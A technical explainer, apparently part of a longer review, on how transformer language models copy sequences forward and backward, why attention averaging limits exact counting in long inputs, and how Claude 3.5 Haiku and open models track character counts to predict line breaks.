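C-RASP doesn't predict which tasks are hard for pretrained models at these lengths. The models did poorly at retrieving the token next to the first copy of a repeated token, which a C-RASP program can do, but they copied strings with repeated tokens forward almost perfectly, though no C-RASP program can. However, C-RASP concerns whether a learned solution extends to longer inputs, and 50 tokens is short for these models.

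A more practical test used the history of changes in Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. Each prompt listed 10 to 25 changes, newest first, with a random seven-character identifier for each. The model had to list them in the same order to undo them, or oldest first to apply them to another version of the code. The Llama models were almost perfect in the original order and much less accurate in reverse. Veitsman and colleagues left out Qwen because it got at most 10% right, even with five changes.

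In this test, the model still copies each line from left to right and has to jump back to the start of the line above only when it reaches the end of a line, so the test isn't a pure case of anti-induction. The result shows that reversing a list is harder for Llama, but other weaknesses could contribute to the difficulty.

### Cutting each circuit

To test whether models use these circuits, Veitsman and colleagues cut the pathways that define them. They first ran the model while preventing every token in the string from attending to the one before it, and saved the keys and values. They then ran it again, replacing the keys that the copying positions match against with the saved ones to remove induction, or replacing the values instead to remove anti-induction. They did this in all heads at once, so the result doesn't depend on a cutoff for what counts as an induction head.

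Removing induction ruined forward copying and barely affected backward copying, while removing anti-induction had the opposite effect. Pretrained models therefore have a working anti-induction circuit, but it seems to be weaker than the induction circuit. When the models copied, their heads attended more strongly to the token after the match, as induction requires, than to the matching token, as anti-induction requires. This difference in attention is weaker evidence than the removal results, because a duplicate-token head also attends to earlier copies of the current token without necessarily retrieving what came before them.

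### Fine-tuning removes the asymmetry

If pretraining causes the asymmetry, training on both directions should remove it. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each task separately, using inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. They shifted the position numbers by random amounts during training so that GPT-2 also learned its vectors for later positions.

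Fine-tuning largely removed the difference between directions. The fine-tuned model had perfect accuracy on the longer inputs for all six tasks that have a C-RASP program, three in each direction. On the other four tasks, it learned the training data but lost accuracy on longer inputs. Fine-tuning strengthened the anti-induction heads when the task was backward copying and the induction heads when it was forward copying.

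The experiment used only one pretrained model, GPT-2, which has absolute positions, whereas Llama and Qwen use RoPE. To test RoPE, Veitsman and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch. Models trained to retrieve a single token generalized to longer inputs in both directions, as predicted. But models trained to copy whole strings of unique tokens didn't generalize perfectly in either direction. The researchers got the predicted result only by applying the retrieval models one token at a time. A RoPE model can therefore represent the solution, but ordinary training on copying didn't reliably produce it.

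### Copying goes wrong where a token has several continuations

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) had already found that small transformers extend copying to longer strings much more easily when no token repeats. In that case, an induction head always has exactly one position to attend to.

Suppose a model is copying "a b c a d" and has written "a b c a". The next token should be "d". But "a" was followed by "b" at the start of both the original and the copy, so an induction head that matches only the current token finds two continuations with "b" and one with "d". Matching the last two tokens, "c a", would give "d", but two tokens aren't enough when the text repeats a longer stretch, sometimes a whole sentence.

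Position would identify the right token in every case, because the fifth token of the copy always comes from the fifth token of the original. With one separator between them, the token to copy is always as many places back as the original is long, which is five in this example. A head could look back five tokens, but the distance would change for a string of a different length. Models can learn these distances for the lengths they train on, but Urrutia and colleagues found that heads that count back a variable distance extend poorly to longer inputs. C-RASP leaves out counting back a variable distance for the same reason.

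Trained models use several cues to choose between matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) found that small transformers combine partial matches and give more weight to a match on the most recent token than to a match on the one before it. Larger models use more than exact matches. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compared heads with a rule that picks the earlier copy preceded by the longest run of matching tokens. The heads and the rule picked the same copy only about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, only the heads were right, and the copy they chose usually had no matching token before it.

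Veitsman and colleagues tested whether ambiguity causes errors in large models by asking Llama and Qwen to copy paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a mock-Latin filler text, each about 500 tokens long. They shuffled words and repeated some sentences so that meaning would be little help and many tokens would have more than one continuation. They then aligned each copy with its original and found the last correct token before every error.

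In all the models, that token was almost always ambiguous. In one example, the original ended with "tempora magnam." but the model wrote "tempora magnam velit neque" and continued into another sentence, because "velit" had followed "magnam" earlier in the paragraph. After one such mistake, the model can continue from a different part of the text, and sometimes it never returns to the correct place.

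About 45% of the distinct tokens in a paragraph were ambiguous, and errors at ambiguous tokens look far more common than chance against that baseline. The share of positions that hold ambiguous tokens would be a better baseline, and it is probably higher than 45% because a token must occur at least twice to be ambiguous. Still, an error rate near zero at unambiguous tokens is what one would expect if induction heads do the copying.

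With the same prompts, even the smaller models perfectly copied 500 passages of similar length from new scientific papers. Those passages must also contain many ambiguous tokens, such as "the", but meaning may help the models tell them apart. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of induction head in models with about 7 billion parameters. Token induction heads copy the next token, while concept induction heads attend to the end of the next word and carry its meaning. Switching off the token heads in Llama-2-7B stopped it from copying random tokens, but it could still copy lists of English words. When they switched off 32 of these heads and asked it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Lorem Ipsum has little meaning to copy, so a model has to rely mainly on the token heads.

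Copying correctly also requires stopping at the right place, which in Llama involves the countdown heads.

### Attention by lag

The lag of a token is its position relative to the earlier copy of the current token. In "p t k d t", where the final "t" is the current token, "k" is at lag +1 and "p" is at lag −1. Ji-An and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a random sequence twice and averaged each head's attention scores by lag. Its strongest induction head, L5H1, mostly attended to lag +1. It also gave higher scores to tokens near the earlier copy than to distant ones, and to tokens after that copy than to tokens before it. People recalling a word list show a similar pattern. After one word they tend to recall its neighbours, and they recall the following word more often than the preceding one.

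In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) tracked these curves as they trained GPT-2 models. In the heads with a peak at lag +1, attention fell off gradually over about three tokens on the positive side, but not on the negative side.

These curves are weak evidence of a general preference for moving forward, because the researchers chose heads that attend to lag +1. Measuring the whole model's predictions avoids this problem. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the middle word, and averaged the predictions over 5,000 orderings. Qwen, Gemma and instruction-tuned Mistral gave the highest probability to the word at lag +1, with no matching peak at −1. Base Mistral tended to repeat the same word, and Llama had almost no preference.

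Switching off induction heads reduced the peak at lag +1. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the probability at that lag was 4.3% with one induction head switched off and 1.4% with 100, compared with 6.9% when 100 random heads were switched off instead. The difference between induction heads and random heads was less clear in the base Gemma model, where switching off 100 random heads reduced the probability from 7.1% to 0.5%, nearly as much as switching off 100 induction heads did.

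Llama has induction heads despite its flat curve. When the prompt included examples of lists followed by exact copies, the instruction-tuned Llama model moved to the next item 98% of the time. This fell to 28% with 50 induction heads switched off, compared with 90% with 50 random heads switched off. One repeated word is poor evidence that a whole list is about to repeat, so it makes sense for a model to need more evidence before moving to the next item.

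### Training data or architecture?

Veitsman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. Ordinary text often repeats names, phrases and quotations in their original order, and rarely repeats them backward. Next-token prediction therefore rewards induction much more often than anti-induction. The fine-tuning result supports this explanation, since the same architecture learned to copy in both directions once the training data required it. But Veitsman and colleagues didn't analyse the pretraining data, and fine-tuning started from a model that already had some anti-induction heads.

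The architecture could still make one circuit easier to learn, even if it can represent both. In a two-layer model without feed-forward networks, Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads depended on earlier heads through their keys, while connections between heads through values had little effect on the predictions. Anti-induction needs connections through values. But that model also learned from ordinary text, where such connections may have been of little use.

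In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on a large text collection, to which they added short snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. Depending on the model, the second half was in the original order, in reverse, or a random mix of the two. Backward snippets produced almost no anti-induction. The highest anti-induction score in any model was about 0.04, in one trained on forward snippets, while induction scores came close to 1 in the two smaller sizes.

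At first sight, this suggests that the architecture resists anti-induction. But the experiment has three weaknesses:

- **Few backward examples.** The chance of inserting a snippet before each document started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. A snippet has 41 tokens and a document can have 1,024, so if most documents were full length, snippets made up only about 1% of the tokens. Any circuit they created could also have faded as they became rarer.
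- **A forward test.** The score measures attention to the matching token when a sequence repeats in its original order. A model that had learned to copy backward only after seeing a reversal would have no reason to do so here.
- **No test of the behaviour.** Sabry and Belz measured attention, perplexity and performance on standard tasks, but not whether the models could copy backward.

The evidence therefore favours training data as the main cause, though anti-induction may also be somewhat harder to learn. A better test would give models equal amounts of forward and backward repetition throughout pretraining, then measure copying in both directions. Training on documents written in reverse wouldn't work, because a phrase and its repeat would both be reversed and still match in order.

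## Why averaging attention loses exact counts in long inputs

An induction head needs only one earlier copy of a token, but a head that counts how often a token has occurred has to combine information from every copy. This is difficult because softmax attention produces an average.

### Turning a proportion into a count

Suppose a head attends equally to every token, and the value is 1 for "a" and 0 for anything else. On "a b a c" it outputs 0.5. On "a b a c a b a c" it also outputs 0.5, although "a" occurs twice as often. If the head instead attends only to the copies of "a", it outputs 1 for any number of copies, because the weights add up to 1.

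The standard remedy is an anchor, a token that always receives some attention and has a different value from the matches. The arithmetic is the same as for the uniform head that finds absolute position, with the anchor in place of the start token, but this head counts only the matching tokens. If the anchor has a value of 1, the $n$ matches have a value of 0 and all their scores are equal, the head outputs $1/(n+1)$, which the feed-forward network can convert to $n$. The difference between its outputs for $n$ and $n+1$ matches is $1/((n+1)(n+2))$:

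| Matches $n$ | Output for $n$ | Output for $n+1$ | Gap | Gap relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1667 | 0.1429 | 0.024 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.01961 | 0.01923 | 0.00038 | 1.9% |
| 500 | 0.001996 | 0.001992 | 0.0000040 | 0.2% |

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Near 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.000015 apart. This is almost four times the gap between the two outputs at $n = 500$, so both round to the same number. If the model stores its output in this format, 189 and 190 are the first neighbouring counts to produce identical outputs. In a 32-bit format, this wouldn't happen below ten million matches.

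Larger value vectors don't help, because they scale up the rounding error along with the gap. A higher score for the anchor doesn't help either. If the anchor gets 500 times the weight of a match, the output falls from 0.5 at 500 matches to 0.4995 at 501. That gap is over 100 times larger than with equal weights, but it is only 0.1% of the output, so bfloat16 still rounds it away.

In real text, tokens that don't match also receive some attention. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains five copies of a token, one of which serves as the anchor. If the copies score 5 points higher than the other tokens, each gets 8.5% of the attention instead of 20%, and the feed-forward network would calculate about 12 copies. With a 10-point advantage, each copy gets 19.8%, which is close enough to give a count of five. To keep the count accurate, the advantage has to grow with the logarithm of the text's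 length.

Comparing two counts is easier. To check whether "a" outnumbers "b", a uniform head can use values of 1 for "a" and −1 for "b", and the sign of the output gives the answer. In a text of $N$ tokens, a difference of one changes this output by $1/N$, a much larger gap than in the anchor method when most tokens match.

### What the proofs establish

In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) analyse how a transformer could count how often a text's last token appears in it. One solution gives each of the $m$ tokens in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others. An attention head that weights all positions equally collects the frequencies of all tokens at once, and the feed-forward network picks out the last token's frequency. This gives an exact count if the stream's width $d$ is at least $m$ and the model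 has access to the text's length. If $m$ is at least $2d$, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and for some texts of $n$ tokens the error is at least proportional to $\sqrt{n}$.

Language models have far more tokens in their vocabulary than dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. The anchor method still works, with the last token as its own anchor, but the feed-forward network has to compute $1/x$ very precisely. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the feed-forward network's width must then grow in proportion to the length of the text.

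They also prove a bound for transformers with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, whatever method they use. Take a text with $N$ copies of one token, followed by either the same token or a different one. On at least one such text,

$$\text{error} \ge \frac{N}{2} - \frac{(H K_1 K_2)^L R}{m^{1/d} - 1}$$

Here $R$ limits the size of the embeddings, $K_1$ limits how much a value matrix can stretch a vector, and $K_2$ limits how much a feed-forward network can amplify a difference between two inputs. When many embeddings share a few dimensions, two of them must be close together, so a network with limited amplification can't map them to outputs that differ by $N$.

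This bound is almost uninformative for large models. For Llama-3.1-8B, $1/(m^{1/d} - 1)$ is about 350. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the other factor is extremely large unless $K_1 K_2$ is very small. When that factor is so large, the right-hand side is negative for any realistic text, so the bound doesn't rule out perfect counting.

The bound is more relevant to the small transformers that Yehudai and colleagues trained, which had widths of 16 to 64. These counted well with small vocabularies but did little better than guessing once the vocabulary was much larger than the width. Adding layers and heads only delayed this. Models trained on 50-token texts also failed on longer ones.

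In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They prove that the two sequences' final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, so a model with limited precision eventually has to give both the same answer. In Gemma 7B, adding one more "1" to a string of about 50 ones changed the final vector by little more than the rounding error. When the digits varied, the vectors became this close only at longer lengths.

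The proof assumes that positional information fades to zero with distance. RoPE doesn't satisfy this assumption, because rotating a vector doesn't shrink it, so the theorem doesn't directly cover Gemma. The collapse measured in Gemma is still evidence that something similar happens there. Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model, to count tokens in sequences of many lengths. Its most common answer was 100, which suggests it was estimating.

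### Attention outputs vary less in long inputs

If a head averages $N$ unrelated tokens evenly, the standard deviation of each entry in its output is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The output therefore varies a tenth as much across texts of 10,000 tokens as across texts of 100 tokens. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) prove in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* that, for a fixed query, the variance goes to zero as the input gets longer if the tokens are independent and their average value vector is zero.

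Real text doesn't meet these conditions, so they also measured the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. With random tokens and no positional encoding, the standard deviation fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. It also fell clearly with RoPE and with ordinary sentences. A feed-forward network trained on short texts therefore receives unfamiliar inputs when the text is long.

Layer normalisation reduces this problem. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Li and colleagues added it directly after attention in one-layer models trained to find the largest item in lists of up to 16 items. Accuracy rose from 78% to 81% on lists of 1,024 items and from 21% to 23% on lists of 16,384. Normalisation kept the overall size of the vectors more stable, but each entry still varied less between inputs as the lists grew longer.

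These models had to retrieve an item, but normalisation could harm counting. If a head writes $1/(n+1)$ along a single direction, the count affects only the vector's size, and rescaling every vector to the same size erases it. The count survives if the matches have a value in another direction, because the direction of the mixture then changes with $n$.

### How trained models count lists

A model could also keep a running count and update it at each item. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, by Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), reports such a count in Qwen2.5-7B on lists of up to nine items. They copied an item's activation into a short prompt that contained one placeholder item and a question about how many items there were. When all the items in the original list were the same word, the model's answer matched the copied item's place in that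 list with a probability of about 1 for the first five items and 0.84 for the ninth. When the words were different, the probability was 0.57 for the fifth item and 0.12 for the ninth.

The last item carries most of the information about the total. Setting its activation to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 0.95 on average, compared with 0.03 for the question. In another experiment, Hasani and colleagues replaced the activations of a list's first few items with those of the last few items of a longer list. The count at the next item then continued from the longer list's count, so the model seems to build each item's count on the one before it.

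Small counts became distinguishable in early layers and larger ones only in later layers, as expected if each update needs the result of the previous one. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) notes that a transformer can update a counter only a fixed number of times because it has a fixed number of layers. A head that averages over all matches avoids this limit but has the precision problem instead.

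*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found heads that gather information from many matches at once. The researchers scattered up to 20 short records through long passages and asked 12 pairs of models or model settings how many there were. When the models answered immediately, median accuracy in 1,000-token passages was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20.

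In Qwen3-8B, some heads, mostly in layers 22 to 29, spread their attention over most of the records just before the answer. Switching off 32 of them changed the answer by 54.5% of the true count on average, compared with 4% for random heads in the same layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, switching off six such heads changed the answer by 25%, compared with 6% for random heads.

The records these heads attend to also carry a noisy running count. A linear probe predicted this count in Qwen with an $R^2$ of 0.91, but when Shan and colleagues matched each record's activation to the count with the nearest average activation, they got the right count only 46% of the time.

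### Errors on short lists have other causes

The outputs for 10 and 11 matches, 1/11 and 1/12, differ by about 8%, a difference bfloat16 can easily represent. Many models still miscount lists of this length, so rounding can't be the whole explanation.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models to count ten repetitions of "apple". Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. In the 3B model, the feed-forward network in layer 26 pushed the answer towards 14. When Venkatesh replaced that network's output with its average output on lists of different words, the answer became 11. Commas or line breaks between the words led to the correct answer of 10.

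A linear probe predicted the true count throughout both models with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93, and Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the count correctly but fail to output it. The probe is weak evidence for this because the prompts differed only in the number of repeated words, so each extra word also moved the final token one place to the right. A probe that read this token's position would predict the count equally well.

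Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models the same lists of 3 to 15 items. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-32B was right on every ten-item list but on only 5% of eleven-item lists, and its wrong answers for odd lengths were often a nearby even number. A gradual loss of precision would not produce this pattern. When Llama-3.1-70B was wrong, it almost always undercounted. Across the seven models, probes recovered the true count in 85–96% of the wrong answers, but longer lists also tended to have more tokens, so the probes may have partly relied on token length.

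Fine-tuning can correct many of these errors. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) trained a small addition to the query and value matrices of Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on counting things named in a passage rose from 7% to 94.5–97% across three runs. The architecture can therefore support counting at this scale, even if ordinary training didn't teach the model to do it reliably.

Crowding does seem to matter at higher counts. Bai and Mehrotra found in *Count Me If You Can* that the average activations for neighbouring counts were three to six times closer together at high counts than at low ones in two models with about 30 billion parameters. The anchor method would produce this kind of crowding, but so would many other ways of representing numbers. Suppressing parts of the late feed-forward networks improved accuracy on high counts by up to 20%, so the final layers also contribute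 to these errors.

### Tokenisation is a separate problem

To count the letters in a word, a model needs information about which letters the word's tokens contain. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies this task with prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is". A tokenizer can also change the number of units to count, for example by merging "11111" into fewer than five tokens.

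Neither problem explains the errors on word lists. Venkatesh checked that the ten repeated words were exactly ten tokens in every model. Ait Hou and colleagues included lists of random strings, which had about four times as many tokens per item as lists of common words. All seven models were more accurate on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Random strings are more distinctive, which may have helped, but splitting items into more tokens clearly didn't make counting harder overall.

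### Writing out the count

If a model numbers the items as it lists them, it can copy the last number as its answer. A head then attends to one token instead of averaging over $n$, so the $1/(n+1)$ limit no longer applies. The model also runs all its layers for each new token, so the number of layers no longer limits how often it can update the count.

Shan and colleagues compared models' immediate answers with their answers after written reasoning, in which the models usually listed the records. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. While Qwen3-8B wrote its list, some heads attended mainly to the next record in the passage. Its activations at the listed items also encoded the count much more clearly than its activations at the passage's records did when it answered immediately. On ten-record passages, picking the count whose average activation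 was nearest gave the right count 98% of the time for the listed items, compared with 46% for the passage's records.

To find out where the final answer came from, Shan and colleagues kept the written reasoning and set the activations at the original records to zero. Accuracy stayed at 97%. When they zeroed the activations at the reasoning instead, accuracy fell to 1%.

Qwen could also track its position in unnumbered lists. When Shan and colleagues copied the activation at one listed item to the item before it, the model skipped ahead to the record after the copied item in 24 of 30 cases. They interpret the activation as a counter, but it also contains the item's name, so the model may have looked for the record that follows that name.

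A model can still make mistakes when it writes out a list. If it has a 1% chance of missing each record, it lists all 20 records correctly 82% of the time, but all 200 only 13%. Longer passages also make each record harder to find. When Gemma-4-E4B reasoned in writing about passages containing five records, it was right every time at 1,000 tokens but only 43% of the time at 20,000. Yehudai and colleagues found that when Gemma 2, an older model, counted step by step, it sometimes added tokens that weren't in the input.

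In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) propose splitting a long list into parts short enough for the model to count, then adding up the results. If a list of 100 items is split into ten equal parts, the model never has to count past 10.

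## How heads count the characters since the last line break

In wrapped text, the character count stays small because it restarts at every line break. Training data contains a lot of wrapped text, for example in source code, email archives and court rulings, and language models learn to predict where the breaks go. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues published a detailed account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

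The dataset is varied prose with its original line breaks removed and the text rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Each line ends at the last word boundary that fits within the width. The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last line break, including the token's own characters.

Several of the tests use a prompt with lines up to 50 characters wide. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten more with its space and full stop, so the line has to break first. If the prompt gives atomic number 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

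### From token lengths to a count

The count starts from the embeddings, which contain information about each token's length. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of tokens for each length from 1 to 14 characters. The averages lie roughly on a circle in two components and oscillate along a third as length increases. Together, the three components account for 70% of the variation. The researchers also found features that respond to short, medium or long tokens. None of these features responds to certain very common tokens, possibly because those tokens have their own features, which include the length.

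A single attention head could in principle add the lengths up. In an idealised version, the head uses the last line break as an attention sink with a value of zero. Each later token on the line takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the attention, so the line break keeps $1 - \alpha j$ after $j$ tokens. The values of these tokens all point in the same direction, and their sizes equal the token lengths $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_j$. The size of the head's output is then

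$$\alpha\,(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_j)$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the output at "forth" in the second line of the wrapped Gettysburg Address is 0.05 × (7 + 8 + 6) = 1.05, which is $\alpha$ times the correct count of 21.

This head can count at most 20 tokens, because each one takes 1/20 of its attention. The count is also accurate only if the line break's score falls as the line gets longer. Suppose the line break always has 20 times the weight of any other token. After ten tokens, each of them gets 1/30 of the attention instead of 1/20, so the head undercounts by a third. To keep each share at 1/20, the line break's weight has to fall from 20 times that of any other token to 10 times over those ten tokens.

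The heads in Haiku's first layer, layer 0, work more crudely. Each one attends only to the line break for a set number of tokens, $s$. It then gradually spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of $r$. The attention pattern alone therefore gives a rough idea of how many tokens the line has. The OV circuit turns this into characters by using an average token length $\mu$ of about 4:

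- If all the attention is on the line break, the head writes a count of about $s\mu$.
- If none is on the line break, the line must have at least about $s + r$ tokens, and the head writes a count of about $(s + r)\mu$.
- If the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average, it adjusts the count up or down.

The head L0H1 attends to the line break for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight. Gurnee and colleagues worked out what it writes in each case:

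| Where L0H1 attends | What this implies | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the line break | At most 3 tokens so far, or about 15 characters | Raises counts of 5–20, lowers counts of 30–80 |
| Only other tokens | About 8 tokens of 5 characters each | A count of about 40 |
| Only other tokens, under 4 characters each | Fewer characters than usual | Also raises 10–35, lowers counts above 40 |
| Only other tokens, 5 characters or more each | More characters than usual | Also lowers 10–35, raises counts above 40 |
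| Both | An intermediate count | A mixture in proportion to the attention |

At "fathers brought forth", L0H1 still attends to the line break, so it writes a count of about 15 when the true count is 21. It would write about the same count after "It is so", which has only 8 characters, because the line break's value contains no information about the words that follow. Other heads have to supply that information. They move their attention away from the line break at different points, and most of them also attend more to long tokens than to short ones.

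### Why the count needs several heads

Gurnee and colleagues summed the outputs of the five most important heads in layer 0 and compared the result with 150 probes, one for each character count. Using the probe with the strongest response to predict the count gave an $R^2$ of 0.93. With eleven heads from the first two layers, $R^2$ rose to 0.97. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, these scores correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 7.5 characters.

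The heads in layer 1 also correct for token length, but they can read the first estimate from the residual stream and refine it. Attention heads affect the count representation about four times as much as feed-forward networks do, so the researchers left the feed-forward networks out of their analysis, which makes their account of the algorithm incomplete.

Several heads also give the count a more useful shape. On its own, each layer-0 head writes along what is almost a straight line. Adding several such outputs can produce a curve. Suppose one head's output rises from 0 to 1 as the count goes from 0 to 20 and then stays there, while a second head does the same between 20 and 40 in another direction:

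| Count | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 30 | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |

The sum moves along one direction and then turns into the other. With more heads and gradual transitions, the path becomes a smooth curve.

A curve is more useful than a straight line for representing 150 counts because vectors on a curve can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions. On a straight line, the model would need to space the counts out to keep neighbouring ones distinguishable despite noise, which would make the vector for 150 far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, which removes most differences in length.

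### The count manifold

The resulting curve is the count manifold. Six dimensions account for 95% of the variation in the average activations, and in the first three the curve looks like a helix. Ten features from the sparse dictionary cover the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, and usually two are active at once. The ranges get wider as the count increases, so the features locate a count of 10 more precisely than a count of 120. Human and animal perception of number loses precision in a similar way.

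The ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. They don't seem to depend much on how the researchers trained the dictionary, since dictionaries of three sizes produced features with similar ranges. Some of the features also depend partly on line width. Three respond to counts of about 20 to 45, but one does so on lines of any width, one responds more on wide lines, and one responds more on lines that are nearly full. The last one also carries some information about remaining distance.

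To test whether the model uses this subspace, Gurnee and colleagues deleted it at one early layer. Loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. Deleting random subspaces of the same size had no comparable effect. This shows that line breaking depends on the subspace. But the deletion removes the whole curve at once, so the test can't show whether the order of the counts along the curve matters.

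In a substitution test on the aluminum prompt, the researchers replaced the activations in three neighbouring early layers with the averages for other character counts. They did this at both the last token and the one before it to keep the two counts consistent. The probability of a line break changed with the substituted count. Changing only the six dimensions of the manifold was enough to alter the model's behaviour, which is good evidence that Haiku reads its count from them. The published sweep covers only one prompt, so it provides little evidence of how precisely the effect holds across texts.

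### Why similarity falls, then rises again

As two character counts move further apart, the similarity between their vectors in Haiku falls below zero, rises above zero again, and then falls once more. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, a term from signal processing for the ripples that appear around a sharp peak.

They explain it with a simplified case. Suppose a model has 150 counts and wants each vector to be similar to its close neighbours and at right angles to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions. To avoid special cases at the ends, place the counts evenly around a circle. The similarity between two counts then depends only on the angle $\phi$ between them, and Fourier analysis can write it as a sum of waves:

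$$s(\phi) = c_0 + 2c_1\cos\phi + 2c_2\cos 2\phi + 2c_3\cos 3\phi + \dots$$

The constant term takes one dimension, and every wave after it takes two. With only five dimensions, the best approximation keeps the constant and the two slowest waves. If the original peak is very narrow, the remaining coefficients are almost equal, and the similarity becomes

$$s(\phi) \approx \frac{1 + 2\cos\phi + 2\cos 2\phi}{5}$$

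| Distance between counts | Angle | Similarity in 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 15 | 36° | 0.65 |
| 30 | 72° | 0.00 |
| 45 | 108° | −0.25 |
| 60 | 144° | 0.00 |
| 75 | 180° | 0.20 |

In the full space, fast waves cancel the slow ones everywhere except near the peak. Without the fast waves, the slow ones leave ripples.

A simulation gave the same pattern without Fourier analysis. The researchers placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. Ringing therefore seems to be a general result of packing many ordered vectors into a few dimensions.

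The explanation also implies that if later layers estimate the count more precisely, the main peak should get narrower and the ripples stronger. Gurnee and colleagues saw this in probes trained after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3. They also found ringing in how Haiku represents the row and column numbers of tables, so the pattern isn't specific to characters.

Subtracting the overall average before comparing vectors can produce negative similarities, but it doesn't explain the ringing, in which similarity rises again further away. On a circle, the subtraction lowers every similarity by the same amount, so a similarity that falls steadily with distance would still do so.

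### Strings that disrupt the count

If heads count from line breaks, another string that attracts the same attention should disturb the count. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a string by checking what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list changes to computer code, some heads that usually attend from one line break to the previous one attended to "@@" instead. This makes sense because "@@" marks a header, and the text that matters starts after it.

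The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the break reliably. To check whether any odd string would do this, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, and the break usually remained the top prediction. A few strings had much larger effects, including ">>", "}}" and "||", and nearly all of these look like code or delimiters. Strings that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

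The effect also occurred when the researchers asked the model directly which of two texts was shorter. Inserting "@@" changed its answer, regardless of the order of the options. But when the text after "@@" was longer than the other option, the model picked the other option, as one would expect if "@@" restarts the count.

These tests support the idea that the heads count from line breaks, because the researchers found the string "@@" by studying the heads and then predicted its effect. The tests show less clearly which quantity the string disturbs. A head that attends from one line break to the previous one measures a finished line, so "@@" could disturb the model's estimate of the line width, its count on the current line, or both.

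### Counting in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's weights, so T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats parts of the study on models with public weights. It uses 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, a linear probe at every layer predicts the number of characters since the last line break. The table gives the layer where the probe did best and the share of due line breaks that the model predicted.

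| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variation in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (four sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not given | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (whole family) | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |

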